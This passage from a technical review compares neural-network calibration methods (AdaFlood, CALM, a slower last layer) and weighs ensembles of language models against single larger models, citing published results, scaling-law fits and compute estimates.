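| 50 | 98% | 49 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |

The last column assumes 20 training tokens per parameter. Computing the levels takes one more forward pass over the data, which is negligible for an image classifier that trains for 300 passes but adds a third of the training compute for a language model that trains on its text once. Even without that pass, using five folds multiplies the total compute by five. The same compute could train a single model with about 157 billion parameters on proportionally more text.

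Language models would probably also gain less from AdaFlood during pre-training. Developers usually show a model most of its pre-training text only once or a few times, so it has less opportunity to memorise. AdaFlood is better suited to fine-tuning on a small set of examples, which also takes much less compute. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens of fine-tuning text, the nine extra runs for ten folds would take about 3.8 × 10²² operations, or 6% of the compute for pre-training.

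### Fine-tuning one auxiliary network instead of training ten

As a shortcut for larger networks, Bae and colleagues trained one auxiliary network on the whole training set. For each fold, they then reset its last few layers to random values and retrained those layers without that fold. The early layers mostly detect general features, so a single example should have little effect on them, and resetting the last layers should remove most of what the network memorised.

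Training ten separate networks, as in the original method, took three to four times as long as this shortcut. The ten networks require the equivalent of nine full training runs, so the shortcut requires the equivalent of two or three, which is still more than training one extra peer model.

The shortcut makes the levels less accurate, because the early layers have seen every example. Bae and colleagues compared its levels with those from 50 separate networks, each trained on 98% of the data. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods order the examples identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.63. They call this healthy, but the two methods can still disagree considerably about which examples are hard. The shortcut didn't reduce the main network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where both variants reached about 91%. They did not compare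 the two variants on calibration.

### What AdaFlood achieved

The journal version, *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ren and colleagues, 2024), measures calibration on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results are less informative because the networks are usually so confident on that dataset that calibration is hard to measure. The table shows the CIFAR-100 results for ResNet18, a network with about 11 million parameters. The auxiliary network was also a ResNet18, fine-tuned with ten folds.

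| Training method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Extra full training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 61.5% | 18.3% | 0 |
| Flooding | 61.0% | 14.0% | 0 |
| iFlood | 61.6% | 19.8% | 0 |
| AdaFlood | 62.3% | 5.5% | 2 to 3 |

AdaFlood cut calibration error by more than two thirds, with little variation over three runs. iFlood did slightly worse than ordinary training, partly because its single flood level caps confidence even on easy images. Distillation from a teacher trained on the same images reached 61.3% accuracy, no better than ordinary training. Bae and colleagues argue that a teacher's predictions on examples it has seen are a poor measure of uncertainty.

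The calibration comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which cut the ECE of a deeper network on the same dataset to 1.26% in 2017. Bae and colleagues set aside 10,000 labelled images to choose $\gamma$ and the other settings, more than enough to fit a temperature. So the experiment shows that targets from held-out copies work much better than a constant target, but not that they justify two or three extra training runs.

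AdaFlood has a clearer advantage when many labels are wrong, a problem that a single temperature applied after training can't fix. On CIFAR-10 with random errors in the labels, it matched iFlood at moderate noise and was more accurate once more than about half of the labels were wrong. It also improved predictions of when events such as taxi pick-ups would occur. But auxiliary networks tend to have high losses on rare categories, so AdaFlood may keep the main network's confidence low on them even when the labels are right.

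### CALM: two nested problems

CALM, short for Calibration for Large Models via Bilevel Optimization, is a way to fine-tune language models that have become overconfident in post-training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* because, in temperature scaling, a temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best temperature was 2.18 on multiple-choice exam questions and 0.53 on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. Using 0.53 on the exam questions makes an overconfident model even more confident.

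CALM replaces the single temperature with two numbers for each token in the vocabulary, one that multiplies the token's logit and one that is added to it. Call the whole set of these adjustments $\alpha$ and the model's trainable weights $\theta$. Fine-tuning then becomes a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; H\bigl(\alpha, \theta(\alpha)\bigr) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta;\alpha)$$

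The inner problem is to find, for given adjustments, the weights with the lowest log loss on the training examples, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The outer problem is to choose the adjustments so that the resulting model has the highest average entropy $H$ on a separate set of inputs. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. With four options, it is 1.39 when each has 25% and 0.17 when one has 97% and the others 1% each.

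The outer problem needs no labels, but entropy does not measure calibration. Raising entropy always makes the model less confident, which helps an overconfident model only up to a point and harms an underconfident one. The inner problem limits this loss of confidence, because a model that spread its probability evenly over all answers would have a high training loss, but the two problems together do not ensure that the process stops where confidence matches accuracy.

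### Twenty steps on a copy

To solve the outer problem exactly, a developer would need to know how the best weights change when the adjustments change. That calculation involves the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. CALM uses a copy of the model to avoid it. Each update has four steps:

1. Copy the current model and train the copy for 20 steps on the training loss, with the adjustments held fixed.
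2. Subtract the copy's training loss from the main model's. The difference estimates how far the main model is from solving the inner problem.
3. Compute two gradients for the main model, $g_H$ for raising entropy and $g_q$ for closing the gap from step 2.
4. Move the weights and adjustments along $g_H + \lambda g_q$. The factor $\lambda$ is zero if raising entropy already closes the gap fast enough, and otherwise just large enough to ensure that it closes.

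The copy starts as a duplicate of the main model and trains for only 20 steps, so the two remain peers. It serves only to show how much lower the training loss could go, and does not independently assess any answer.

Jin and colleagues measured the resources used by a complete run on one A100 chip with 40 GB of memory. All the training methods used QLoRA, which stores the original network in fewer bits and trains only small adapters. Their Iterate variant alternates between the two problems without keeping a copy. The entropy penalty, another simplification, adds entropy to the ordinary training loss with a fixed weight.

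| Method | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | under 1 minute | 15 GB |
| Iterate | 5 minutes | 20 GB |
| Entropy penalty | 35 minutes | 20 GB |
| CALM | 2 hours | 38 GB |

CALM takes 24 times as long as Iterate and uses nearly twice the memory, almost filling the chip's memory. Most of the extra 18 GB looks avoidable, because two adapted models can share one frozen network. For a typical 7-billion-parameter model, adapters of the size used here have about 160 million weights, so a second set would take less than 3 GB even at 16 bytes per trained weight. The measured increase suggests that the software duplicated much more than the adapters.

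Two hours on one chip is still very little compute compared with pre-training. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the run takes no more than 0.03% of the compute needed to pre-train an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. Searching for good settings takes longer than the run itself. Jin and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of learning rates for each model, which would take about a day. The same search for a 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly nine days on one such chip, if the model fitted in its memory. A large developer could easily supply this compute, so the case for CALM depends on how well it works.

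### What CALM achieved

In the main test, Jin and colleagues trained four models on Alpaca and measured their calibration on multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and other subjects. The table shows the ECE in percent. For reference, the fourth column gives the ECE with a temperature fitted on questions like those in the test.

| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions | Iterate | CALM | Accuracy before and after CALM |
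|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 2.2 | 24.4 | 10.5 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 32.7 | 3.8 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 26.1 | 8.8 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

CALM improved all four models, and on three of them it did better than a temperature fitted on the wrong kind of data. Iterate was far worse. Its only good ECE was on Mistral, where its accuracy was 25.8%, about the same as random guessing among four options.

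Some of the gains in the table are less reliable than they look. Over three runs with different random seeds, Mistral's ECE averaged 14.9% with a standard deviation of 12.1 points, and Llama's averaged 11.0% with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. The ECE of the other two models barely varied. Mistral also lost eight points of accuracy, and Llama lost almost six on a separate set of five standard benchmarks.

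It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the copy. The entropy penalty, which needs no copy, gave an average ECE of 13.5% across the four models, compared with 17.1% for the original models and 7.8% for CALM. CALM's figure rises to 9.7% when its three-run averages are used. The copy may therefore lower ECE by about four to six percentage points, while making training take three to four times as long. The separate adjustments for each token also matter a lot. When Jin and colleagues reduced them to a single pair of numbers for the whole vocabulary, the ECE on Mistral was 31.4% instead of 8.2%. A developer could fit one multiplier and one shift per answer option after training, without a copy, but the comparison doesn't include this method.

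When labelled questions similar to the test were available, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on every model and took less than a minute to fit. CALM's ECE was still higher when it was trained on such questions, at 17.5% on Llama and 25.3% on Mistral. Jin and colleagues chose CALM's learning rates by lowest ECE, which requires labelled questions to calculate. If those questions resembled the test, the researchers could have used them to fit a temperature instead.

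The evidence for CALM is stronger on open questions, where the answer is free text and confidence is the share of sampled responses that agree. After training on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the four models had an average error of 6.7% on TriviaQA, down from 8.5% without correction. Most of the improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral, while the other two models hardly changed. Jin and colleagues did not test temperature scaling in this setting.

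### Calibrating within a single training run

*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, October 2026) also treats calibration as a bilevel problem, but solves it without a copy of the network, extra folds or a separate calibration set. The outer problem is to fit a calibrator, such as a temperature, and the inner problem is to train the rest of the network. The paper borrows terms from game theory, calling the calibrator the leader and the network, which adapts to it, the follower.

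They then make two simplifications. Both levels use the same log loss, and both use the same batch of training examples. One forward and one backward pass therefore give all the gradients, and the method differs from ordinary training only in having two learning rates:

$$\theta_{\text{cal}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{cal}} - \lambda_c \nabla_{\theta_{\text{cal}}} \mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_{\text{net}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{net}} - \lambda_f \nabla_{\theta_{\text{net}}} \mathcal{L}, \qquad \lambda_c < \lambda_f$$

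The calibrator learns more slowly than the network. In the version that Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend, the calibrator is the network's own last layer, with a learning rate 100 times lower than that of the other layers in their main CIFAR-100 experiment. This version adds no parameters, and the only extra work is searching for one more learning rate.

The leader-and-follower picture makes the reason for the improved calibration seem clearer than it is. When both levels minimise the same loss on the same data, the nested problem has the same solutions as ordinary training, so the benefit must come from which solution the network reaches or how soon it stops. One plausible explanation is that enlarging the last layer's weights easily pushes confidence towards 100%, and a low learning rate slows that growth.

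Kalampalikis and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained from scratch, using two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and WRN-28-10) and a small vision transformer. The ResNet-101 results below are averaged over five runs. Lower values are better for log loss and the Brier score.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 90.5% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
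| | Temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| | Matrix scaling | 90.7% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| | Slow last layer | 89.9% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training | 65.0% | 2.98 | 0.60 |
| | Temperature scaling | 65.0% | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| | Matrix scaling | 46.4% | 19.10 | 1.02 |
| | Slow last layer | 70.5% | 1.08 | 0.41 |

On CIFAR-10 the slow last layer did about as well as temperature scaling and worse than matrix scaling. On CIFAR-100 it did much better than either, cutting the ECE from 26.6% to 8.0%, while temperature scaling cut it only to 18.9%. The 18.9% is suspiciously high, given how well a single temperature worked on the same dataset in 2017, and the fitting procedure may have stopped too early. Kalampalikis and colleagues also gave their method a higher starting learning rate than the ordinary network and cut it tenfold every ten passes over the data, which may explain part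 of the gain, including the five extra points of accuracy.

Results on the other networks were closer. The vision transformer had a log loss of 0.76 on CIFAR-10 with either the slow last layer or temperature scaling, compared with 0.81 for ordinary training. With WRN-28-10, the slow last layer had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, but label smoothing had better accuracy and a better Brier score than either. On blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-101 had a log loss of 1.57 with the slow last layer, which was better than the 2.03 with ordinary training but worse than the 1.19 with temperature scaling.

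The method is more convenient when one network has many outputs. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a network to recognise 40 facial attributes, such as smiling, which would normally require 40 temperatures. The slow last layer raised average accuracy from 89.9% to 90.8%. Its log loss was slightly lower than with the 40 temperatures, but its calibration error was higher.

A slower last layer adds no memory or compute per step, so a language model of any size could use one, but Kalampalikis and colleagues tested only images. Their convolutional networks trained for up to 300 passes over small datasets, where memorisation is a major cause of overconfidence. Language models often become overconfident because post-training rewards confident guesses, and a slower last layer would not change those rewards.

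## Ensembles of language models compared with one larger model

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models, so every model has to run on every query. AdaFlood and CALM, by contrast, discard their extra copies of the network once training ends. A developer could use the same compute for one larger model instead of an ensemble.

### Why averaging lowers log loss and confidence

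Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%. Averaging the two gives a forecast of 70%.

| Log loss | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First model (90%) | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Second model (50%) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average of the two losses | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Averaged forecast (70%) | 0.36 | 1.20 |

The averaged forecast has a lower loss than the average member in both cases, though not always a lower loss than the better member. This follows from the shape of the logarithm. The penalty rises ever more steeply as the probability of the actual outcome approaches zero, so moving away from a bad forecast saves more than moving away from a good one costs. In general, if $S$ members give the actual outcome probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_S$, Jensen's inequality guarantees that

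$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \bigl(-\log p_s\bigr).$$

The spread is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. It is zero when the members agree and grows as they disagree.

A second way to combine models is to average their log probabilities and rescale the results to sum to one. This geometric average gives 75% in the example, and its spread is 0.11 whether or not the event happens. A researcher can therefore measure how much the models disagree without knowing the right answers.

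Averaging probabilities also lowers confidence when networks disagree. If one network is 95% sure that a photograph shows a cat and another is 95% sure that it shows a dog, the average gives neither animal much more than 50%. When the networks agree, the average stays about as confident as they are. Separately trained networks often make different mistakes, so confidence tends to fall most on the examples they get wrong, which helps correct overconfidence. But an ensemble of well calibrated models tends to be underconfident, because it is usually more accurate than its members but never more confident on average.

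### Deep ensembles and the larger-model objection

Ensembles became a standard way to improve neural networks' uncertainty estimates after *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) showed that a simple method was enough. The method is to train about five copies of a network on the full training set, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and average their probabilities. Training each network on a different random sample of the data gave worse results, because each one then saw fewer distinct examples.

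On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network had a log loss of 0.959, an ensemble of five had 0.809 and an ensemble of ten had 0.789. The error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1% and then to 18.7%. Most of the benefit came from the first few extra networks. The ensembles also made less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, such as letters given to networks trained only on digits.

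Those experiments compared five networks with one network of the same size, not with one larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued that a single larger network could provide the same benefits as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a single wider image classifier had nearly the same Brier score as an ensemble of four small ones. The two also tended to improve on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their improvements over one small classifier.

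Abe and colleagues then tested the usual explanation for why ensembles are cautious on unfamiliar images. An ensemble's uncertainty is the sum of its members' average uncertainty and their disagreement, and earlier researchers had attributed this caution to the disagreement. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the members disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. The ensembles were also no better calibrated on unfamiliar images than single models that had similar calibration on familiar ones.

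Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single models that performed equally well, not with ones that took the same compute, so their argument doesn't establish which is better on a fixed compute budget. They acknowledge that a single model that performs as well as an ensemble is not always easy to train. Their evidence also comes entirely from image classifiers.

### How much of their error language models share

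The most detailed measurements on language models come from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, published in November. They start from the fact that nobody can predict text perfectly, so even an ideal model would have some log loss. Call that floor $E$. The rest of a model's loss is reducible, and an ensemble splits it into two parts:

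$$\underbrace{\bar{L} - E}_{\text{members' reducible loss}} = \underbrace{\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{remaining error}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{ens}}$ is the ensemble's loss. The members share most of the remaining error. For example, if every model of a given size is too small to learn some pattern, all of them will miss it, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

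Three models from the DataDecide family, each with 1.28 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.510 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Geometrically averaging their predictions reduced the loss to 0.496. If the irreducible loss is 0.334, the models' average reducible loss is 0.176, and the ensemble removes 0.014 of it, or 8%. Three models achieve about two thirds of the reduction that a very large ensemble would, so adding more models could raise the share removed to an estimated limit of 12%.

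Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied how spread changes with size, using models that other developers had trained several times with different random seeds. They added their own character-level models, which predict one byte at a time, and pairs of similar-sized models from two generations of Qwen. They compared 72 ensembles of public models on web pages from August 2026, chosen to reduce the chance that the models had trained on the test text. The largest ensemble was a pair of DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters each.

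In each family, the spread shrank roughly in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Reducible loss followed a steeper power law.

| Family | Sizes used for the spread | Members | Spread exponent $\gamma$ | Reducible loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level models | 0.9–170 million | 2–3 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Pythia | 14–405 million | 6–10 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 76 million–1.3 billion | 3 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
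| DataDecide, Dolma text | 191 million–1.3 billion | 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Delphi | 447 million–9.7 billion | 3 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.5–15 billion | 2 | 0.12 | 0.22 and 0.25 |

For Delphi, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the spread by 37% and the reducible loss by 51%. Larger models in an ensemble therefore disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of their reducible loss. In ensembles with very many members, that share would rise from an estimated 9% at 447 million parameters to 14% at 9.7 billion. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives a share between 13% and 33%, depending on the model family.

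These percentages depend on the floor, which is unknown. It can't be higher than 0.334, the lowest loss any model has achieved on this text, and the fits suggest a value between 0.26 and 0.33. If the true floor were below about 0.14 to 0.20, the share would shrink with size in the public families instead of growing. The spread exponents don't depend on the floor.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) warns that disagreement between networks fades as they get larger. Kirsch grouped networks into several ensembles and compared the ensembles' averages. As each ensemble grew, the disagreement between these averages vanished, even though individual networks still disagreed. Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like one of these ensembles because its layers combine the outputs of many units. In simple networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks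 got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting a trained network into parts. This supports the idea, but Kirsch notes that other explanations are possible. The evidence comes from small networks and image models. In the language-model results, disagreement also falls as models get larger, and error falls faster.

Agreement between two large models is weak evidence that they are right. By the estimate above, more than 85% of the reducible loss would remain in even the largest Delphi ensemble, no matter how many members were added.

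Disagreement between ensemble members can still help show where a model lacks knowledge rather than where the text is unpredictable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the true probabilities, then tried to predict how far each ensemble's members were from the stronger model at each position in the text. For the largest Delphi models, disagreement explained 35% of the variation in this distance, compared with 12% for the entropy of a single model. For the largest Qwen pair, the figures were 54% and 10%. Entropy was the better predictor for the character-level models.

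### When an ensemble would overtake a larger model

An ensemble has a lower loss than a larger model if its spread exceeds the larger model's improvement over the ensemble's average member. Both shrink as the models grow, but the spread shrinks more slowly, so above some size the ensemble should have the lower loss.

To estimate that size, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assume that a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, has a loss of

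$$L = E + aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\alpha}$$

and that an ensemble of $S$ such models has a spread of $(1 - 1/S)\,cN^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ smaller than $\alpha$. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from fits. They also assume that each member divides its compute between size and data in the best way, which makes the last two terms of the loss equal. There are then two fair comparisons.

With matched parameters, the competitor is one model with $SN$ parameters, trained on the same $D$ tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, it takes as much compute to train as the ensemble. The ensemble has the lower loss if each member has more than

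$$N^*_{\text{parameters}} = \left[\frac{a\,(1 - S^{-\alpha})}{c\,(1 - 1/S)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}$$

parameters. With matched compute, the competitor can also use more text. The best use of the budget is a model with $\sqrt{S}\,N$ parameters trained on $\sqrt{S}\,D$ tokens, and the threshold rises to

$$N^*_{\text{compute}} = \left[\frac{2a\,(1 - S^{-\alpha/2})}{c\,(1 - 1/S)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}.$$

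As an illustration, take $a = 0.1$, $c = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, with $N$ in billions. These round numbers roughly resemble the DataDecide results. For a pair, the improvements over a single member, in thousandths of a nat per byte, are:

| Size of each member | Gain from averaging the pair | Gain from one model, matched parameters | Gain from one model, matched compute |
|---|---|---|---|
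| 1 billion | 10.0 | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| 10 billion | 7.1 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 100 billion | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 1 trillion | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

For matched parameters, the bracketed term in the formula is 0.0159/0.01 = 1.59. Raising it to the power 1/(0.25 − 0.15) = 10 gives a threshold of 104 billion parameters per member. For matched compute, the threshold is 159 billion.

The tenth power makes these thresholds very uncertain. If $c$ were 20% higher, the first threshold would fall from 104 billion to 17 billion, and if $c$ were 20% lower, it would rise to almost a trillion. The published estimates are also very uncertain. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues vary only the assumed floor, their threshold for a pair of DataDecide models with matched compute ranges from 20 billion to 750 billion parameters per member. For Pythia with matched parameters, it ranges from 2.9 trillion to 1,600 trillion.

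The prediction also requires both laws to hold far beyond the sizes used to fit them. They can't both hold at every size, because the spread would eventually exceed the reducible loss. In the illustration that happens only at around 10¹⁹ parameters, so it doesn't affect the crossover, but either law could fail at a much smaller size for other reasons.

So far, most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested on ordinary text have had a higher loss than a larger model with the same budget. An ensemble of three character-level models with 6.5 million parameters each had a loss of 0.918, compared with 0.859 for one model slightly larger than the three combined, trained on the same amount of text. For three models of 51 million parameters each, the gap was about half as large (0.795 compared with 0.764).

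In one comparison of DataDecide models, an ensemble of two 371-million-parameter models had a lower loss (0.559) than a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same 29.5 billion tokens (0.565). But the ensemble only tied with a 598-million-parameter model trained with the same compute on 36.7 billion tokens. The single models were partway through their training schedules, and a finished run might have done better.

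Ensembles did better on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal proofs, than on web text. Their members disagreed more on it, sometimes several times as much, and many ensembles had a lower loss than a single model with the same budget. For a developer who cares mainly about such text, ensembles may therefore start to beat single models at a much smaller size.

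### Lower log loss without better calibration

None of these comparisons shows that ensembles improve calibration, because calibration is only one part of log loss. For base models, nearly all of the ensemble's gain seems to come from more accurate predictions of the text.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to recalibrate 45 public base models. They fitted corrections that used only a model's output probabilities, ranging from a single temperature to a small neural network, and measured the log loss on other text. No correction reduced the loss by more than 0.34%. The expected calibration error (ECE) for next-token predictions was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for the Pythia and Qwen models. For the 1.28-billion-parameter DataDecide model trained on C4, the best correction reduced the loss by 0.0008 nats per byte, while averaging three runs reduced it by 0.0139, or 17 times as much.

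These tests don't prove that the models are perfectly calibrated, since a more powerful correction might improve their calibration further. But they do suggest that using an ensemble would do little to improve the calibration of a base model's next-token probabilities. The tests don't cover post-trained models, which are often overconfident and so have more room for improvement.

Averaging the probabilities of well calibrated models may produce an ensemble that is less well calibrated than they are. A fully calibrated model has an average entropy equal to its log loss. Averaging lowers the log loss by the spread but raises the entropy, so the ensemble becomes underconfident. For a pair of DataDecide models with a billion parameters each, the fitted curves imply a gap between entropy and log loss of about 0.02 nats per byte, or 4% of the log loss.

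Geometric averaging seems to avoid most of this problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a temperature to geometric ensembles of their character-level models, the log loss improved by less than 0.0005 bits per byte in every case.

### Sharing part of the training run

One way to make an ensemble cheaper is to train a single model part of the way, copy it, and let the copies finish separately on differently ordered text. Let $b$ be the amount of training before the split and $T$ the total for each model. In character-level models with up to 170 million parameters, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, compared with fully independent models,

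$$\text{share of spread lost} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

| Training shared | Saving on a pair's training compute | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

Sharing even a tenth of the training removes almost a third of the benefit, which suggests that the early steps largely determine which mistakes a model will make. When the two models share half of their training, the pair takes 1.5 times the compute of one model to train and keeps 37% of the spread. Sharing doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the ensemble.

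The last row goes beyond the data, which stop at 62.5% shared training. The formula must fail somewhere in that region, because models that shared all their training would be identical and lose all their spread, whereas the formula gives a loss of only 86%.

Rewarding the copies for disagreeing doesn't solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a reward to the training of one copy, the spread more than doubled, but the models' individual losses rose by nearly as much, so the ensemble's loss barely changed.

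### Ensembles of adapters

Adapters save much more memory, because all the members share one frozen network. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took models that had completed 62.5% of their training and trained pairs of low-rank adapters (LoRA) on the remaining text. These pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of full copies that split at the same point, and 9% to 18% of the spread of independent models. At every size, the pair of adapters also had a higher loss than a single model that had finished training normally. The adapters and full copies used different training settings, so the adapters' limited capacity may not explain the whole difference.

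Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, report much better results for classification. They attached 16 sets of adapters to a pre-trained image model and compared them with 16 complete copies, all fine-tuned from the same starting point. The adapter ensemble needed about 14 times fewer parameters and 9 times less memory to run. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 and HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions.

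| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | One fully fine-tuned network | 76.6% | 14.5% | 1.18 |
| | 16 fully fine-tuned networks | 79.8% | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| | One network with an adapter | 79.6% | 1.4% | 0.67 |
| | 16 adapters | 82.5% | 3.5% | 0.59 |
| HAM10000 | One fully fine-tuned network | 84.1% | 13.9% | 1.14 |
| | 16 fully fine-tuned networks | 85.8% | 10.5% | 0.54 |
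| | One network with an adapter | 83.2% | 8.5% | 0.57 |
| | 16 adapters | 88.0% | 3.7% | 0.34 |

On CIFAR-100, a single adapter accounted for all the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE). Adding 15 more lowered the log loss but raised the ECE from 1.4% to 3.5%, because the single network was already slightly underconfident. Mühlematter and colleagues corrected the ensemble's calibration almost completely with temperature scaling. On the skin images, where the single adapter was overconfident, the ensemble more than halved the calibration error.

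These findings don't contradict the language-model results. The 16 complete networks in the comparison also shared all their pre-training, so they were less independent than separately pre-trained models. Adapter ensembles can evidently reduce overconfidence caused by fine-tuning on a small dataset, but they seem much less able to reveal gaps in what the shared network learned during pre-training.

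### Running one network several times

In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) go further and use one set of weights for every ensemble member. Their method, ParScale, runs the same network $P$ times in parallel on each input. Each run, or stream, has its own learned prefix, a short set of extra inputs that makes the network process the input differently in each stream. The model also learns how to weight the streams' outputs. Each stream adds only about 0.2% more parameters.

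Their theoretical analysis shows why shared errors limit such methods. If the streams' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, simple averaging multiplies the reducible loss by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{P}.$$

If errors were independent ($\rho = 0$), two streams would halve the reducible loss. With $\rho = 0.86$, two streams would remove 7% of it, and no number of streams would remove more than 14%, which is about the limit estimated for ensembles of the largest Delphi models.

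Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 4.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and found that the benefit grew with the logarithm of $P$. Eight streams had the same effect as making the model about 1.7 times larger for general text and 1.8 times larger for code. Eight streams take about eight times the compute per token, so they are a poor use of training compute. They use memory better: for a 1.6-billion-parameter model, matching their performance with a larger model would have increased memory use by 22 times as much. The comparison used log loss and benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether the streams improve calibration.

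### When the supply of text is fixed

The comparison with a larger model changes when a developer runs out of new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, consider this case because the compute spent on pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%. They limited training to 200 million tokens, which could be repeated, and asked how low the log loss could go with unlimited compute.

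Under ordinary settings, larger models eventually memorised the training text and got worse. Kim and colleagues prevented this with weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights throughout training, at up to about 30 times the usual strength. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, so they could estimate the limit it was approaching. They also estimated the limit for ensembles as the number of members grew.

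| Approach | Log loss per token |
|---|---|
| Best single model with ordinary weight decay | 3.75 |
| Ever larger single models with strong weight decay | 3.43 (limit) |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, with settings tuned for one model | 3.34 (limit) |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, with settings tuned for an ensemble | 3.27 (limit) |
| More models and larger models together | 3.17 (limit) |

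An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than a single model of any size was estimated to reach. A large ensemble worked best when each member trained on more repetitions of the data, with less weight decay, than was best for a single model. These settings made each member overfit more, but the members overfitted in different ways, so averaging removed much of the resulting error.

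The limits are extrapolations from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles with few members. Members can also be too small, since the limit for ensembles of 150-million-parameter models was worse than 3.43. But the advantage of ensembles persisted when Kim and colleagues increased the amount of text to 1.6 billion tokens. It also appeared in a more practical test, in which they continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%, and a single model trained with standard settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

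A larger model loses its main advantage when the training data is fixed. If text is plentiful, a developer can spend the budget for a second model on both more parameters and more tokens, and the tokens account for half of the improvement in the matched-compute formula. Without new text, the developer can only add parameters. Ensembles therefore seem most promising for specialised fields with little text, where their members also disagree more.

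Training a single model on an ensemble's output can also avoid the need to run every member. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the new model 3.36, and the best model of that size trained without the ensemble 3.57. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while using an eighth of the compute to run.

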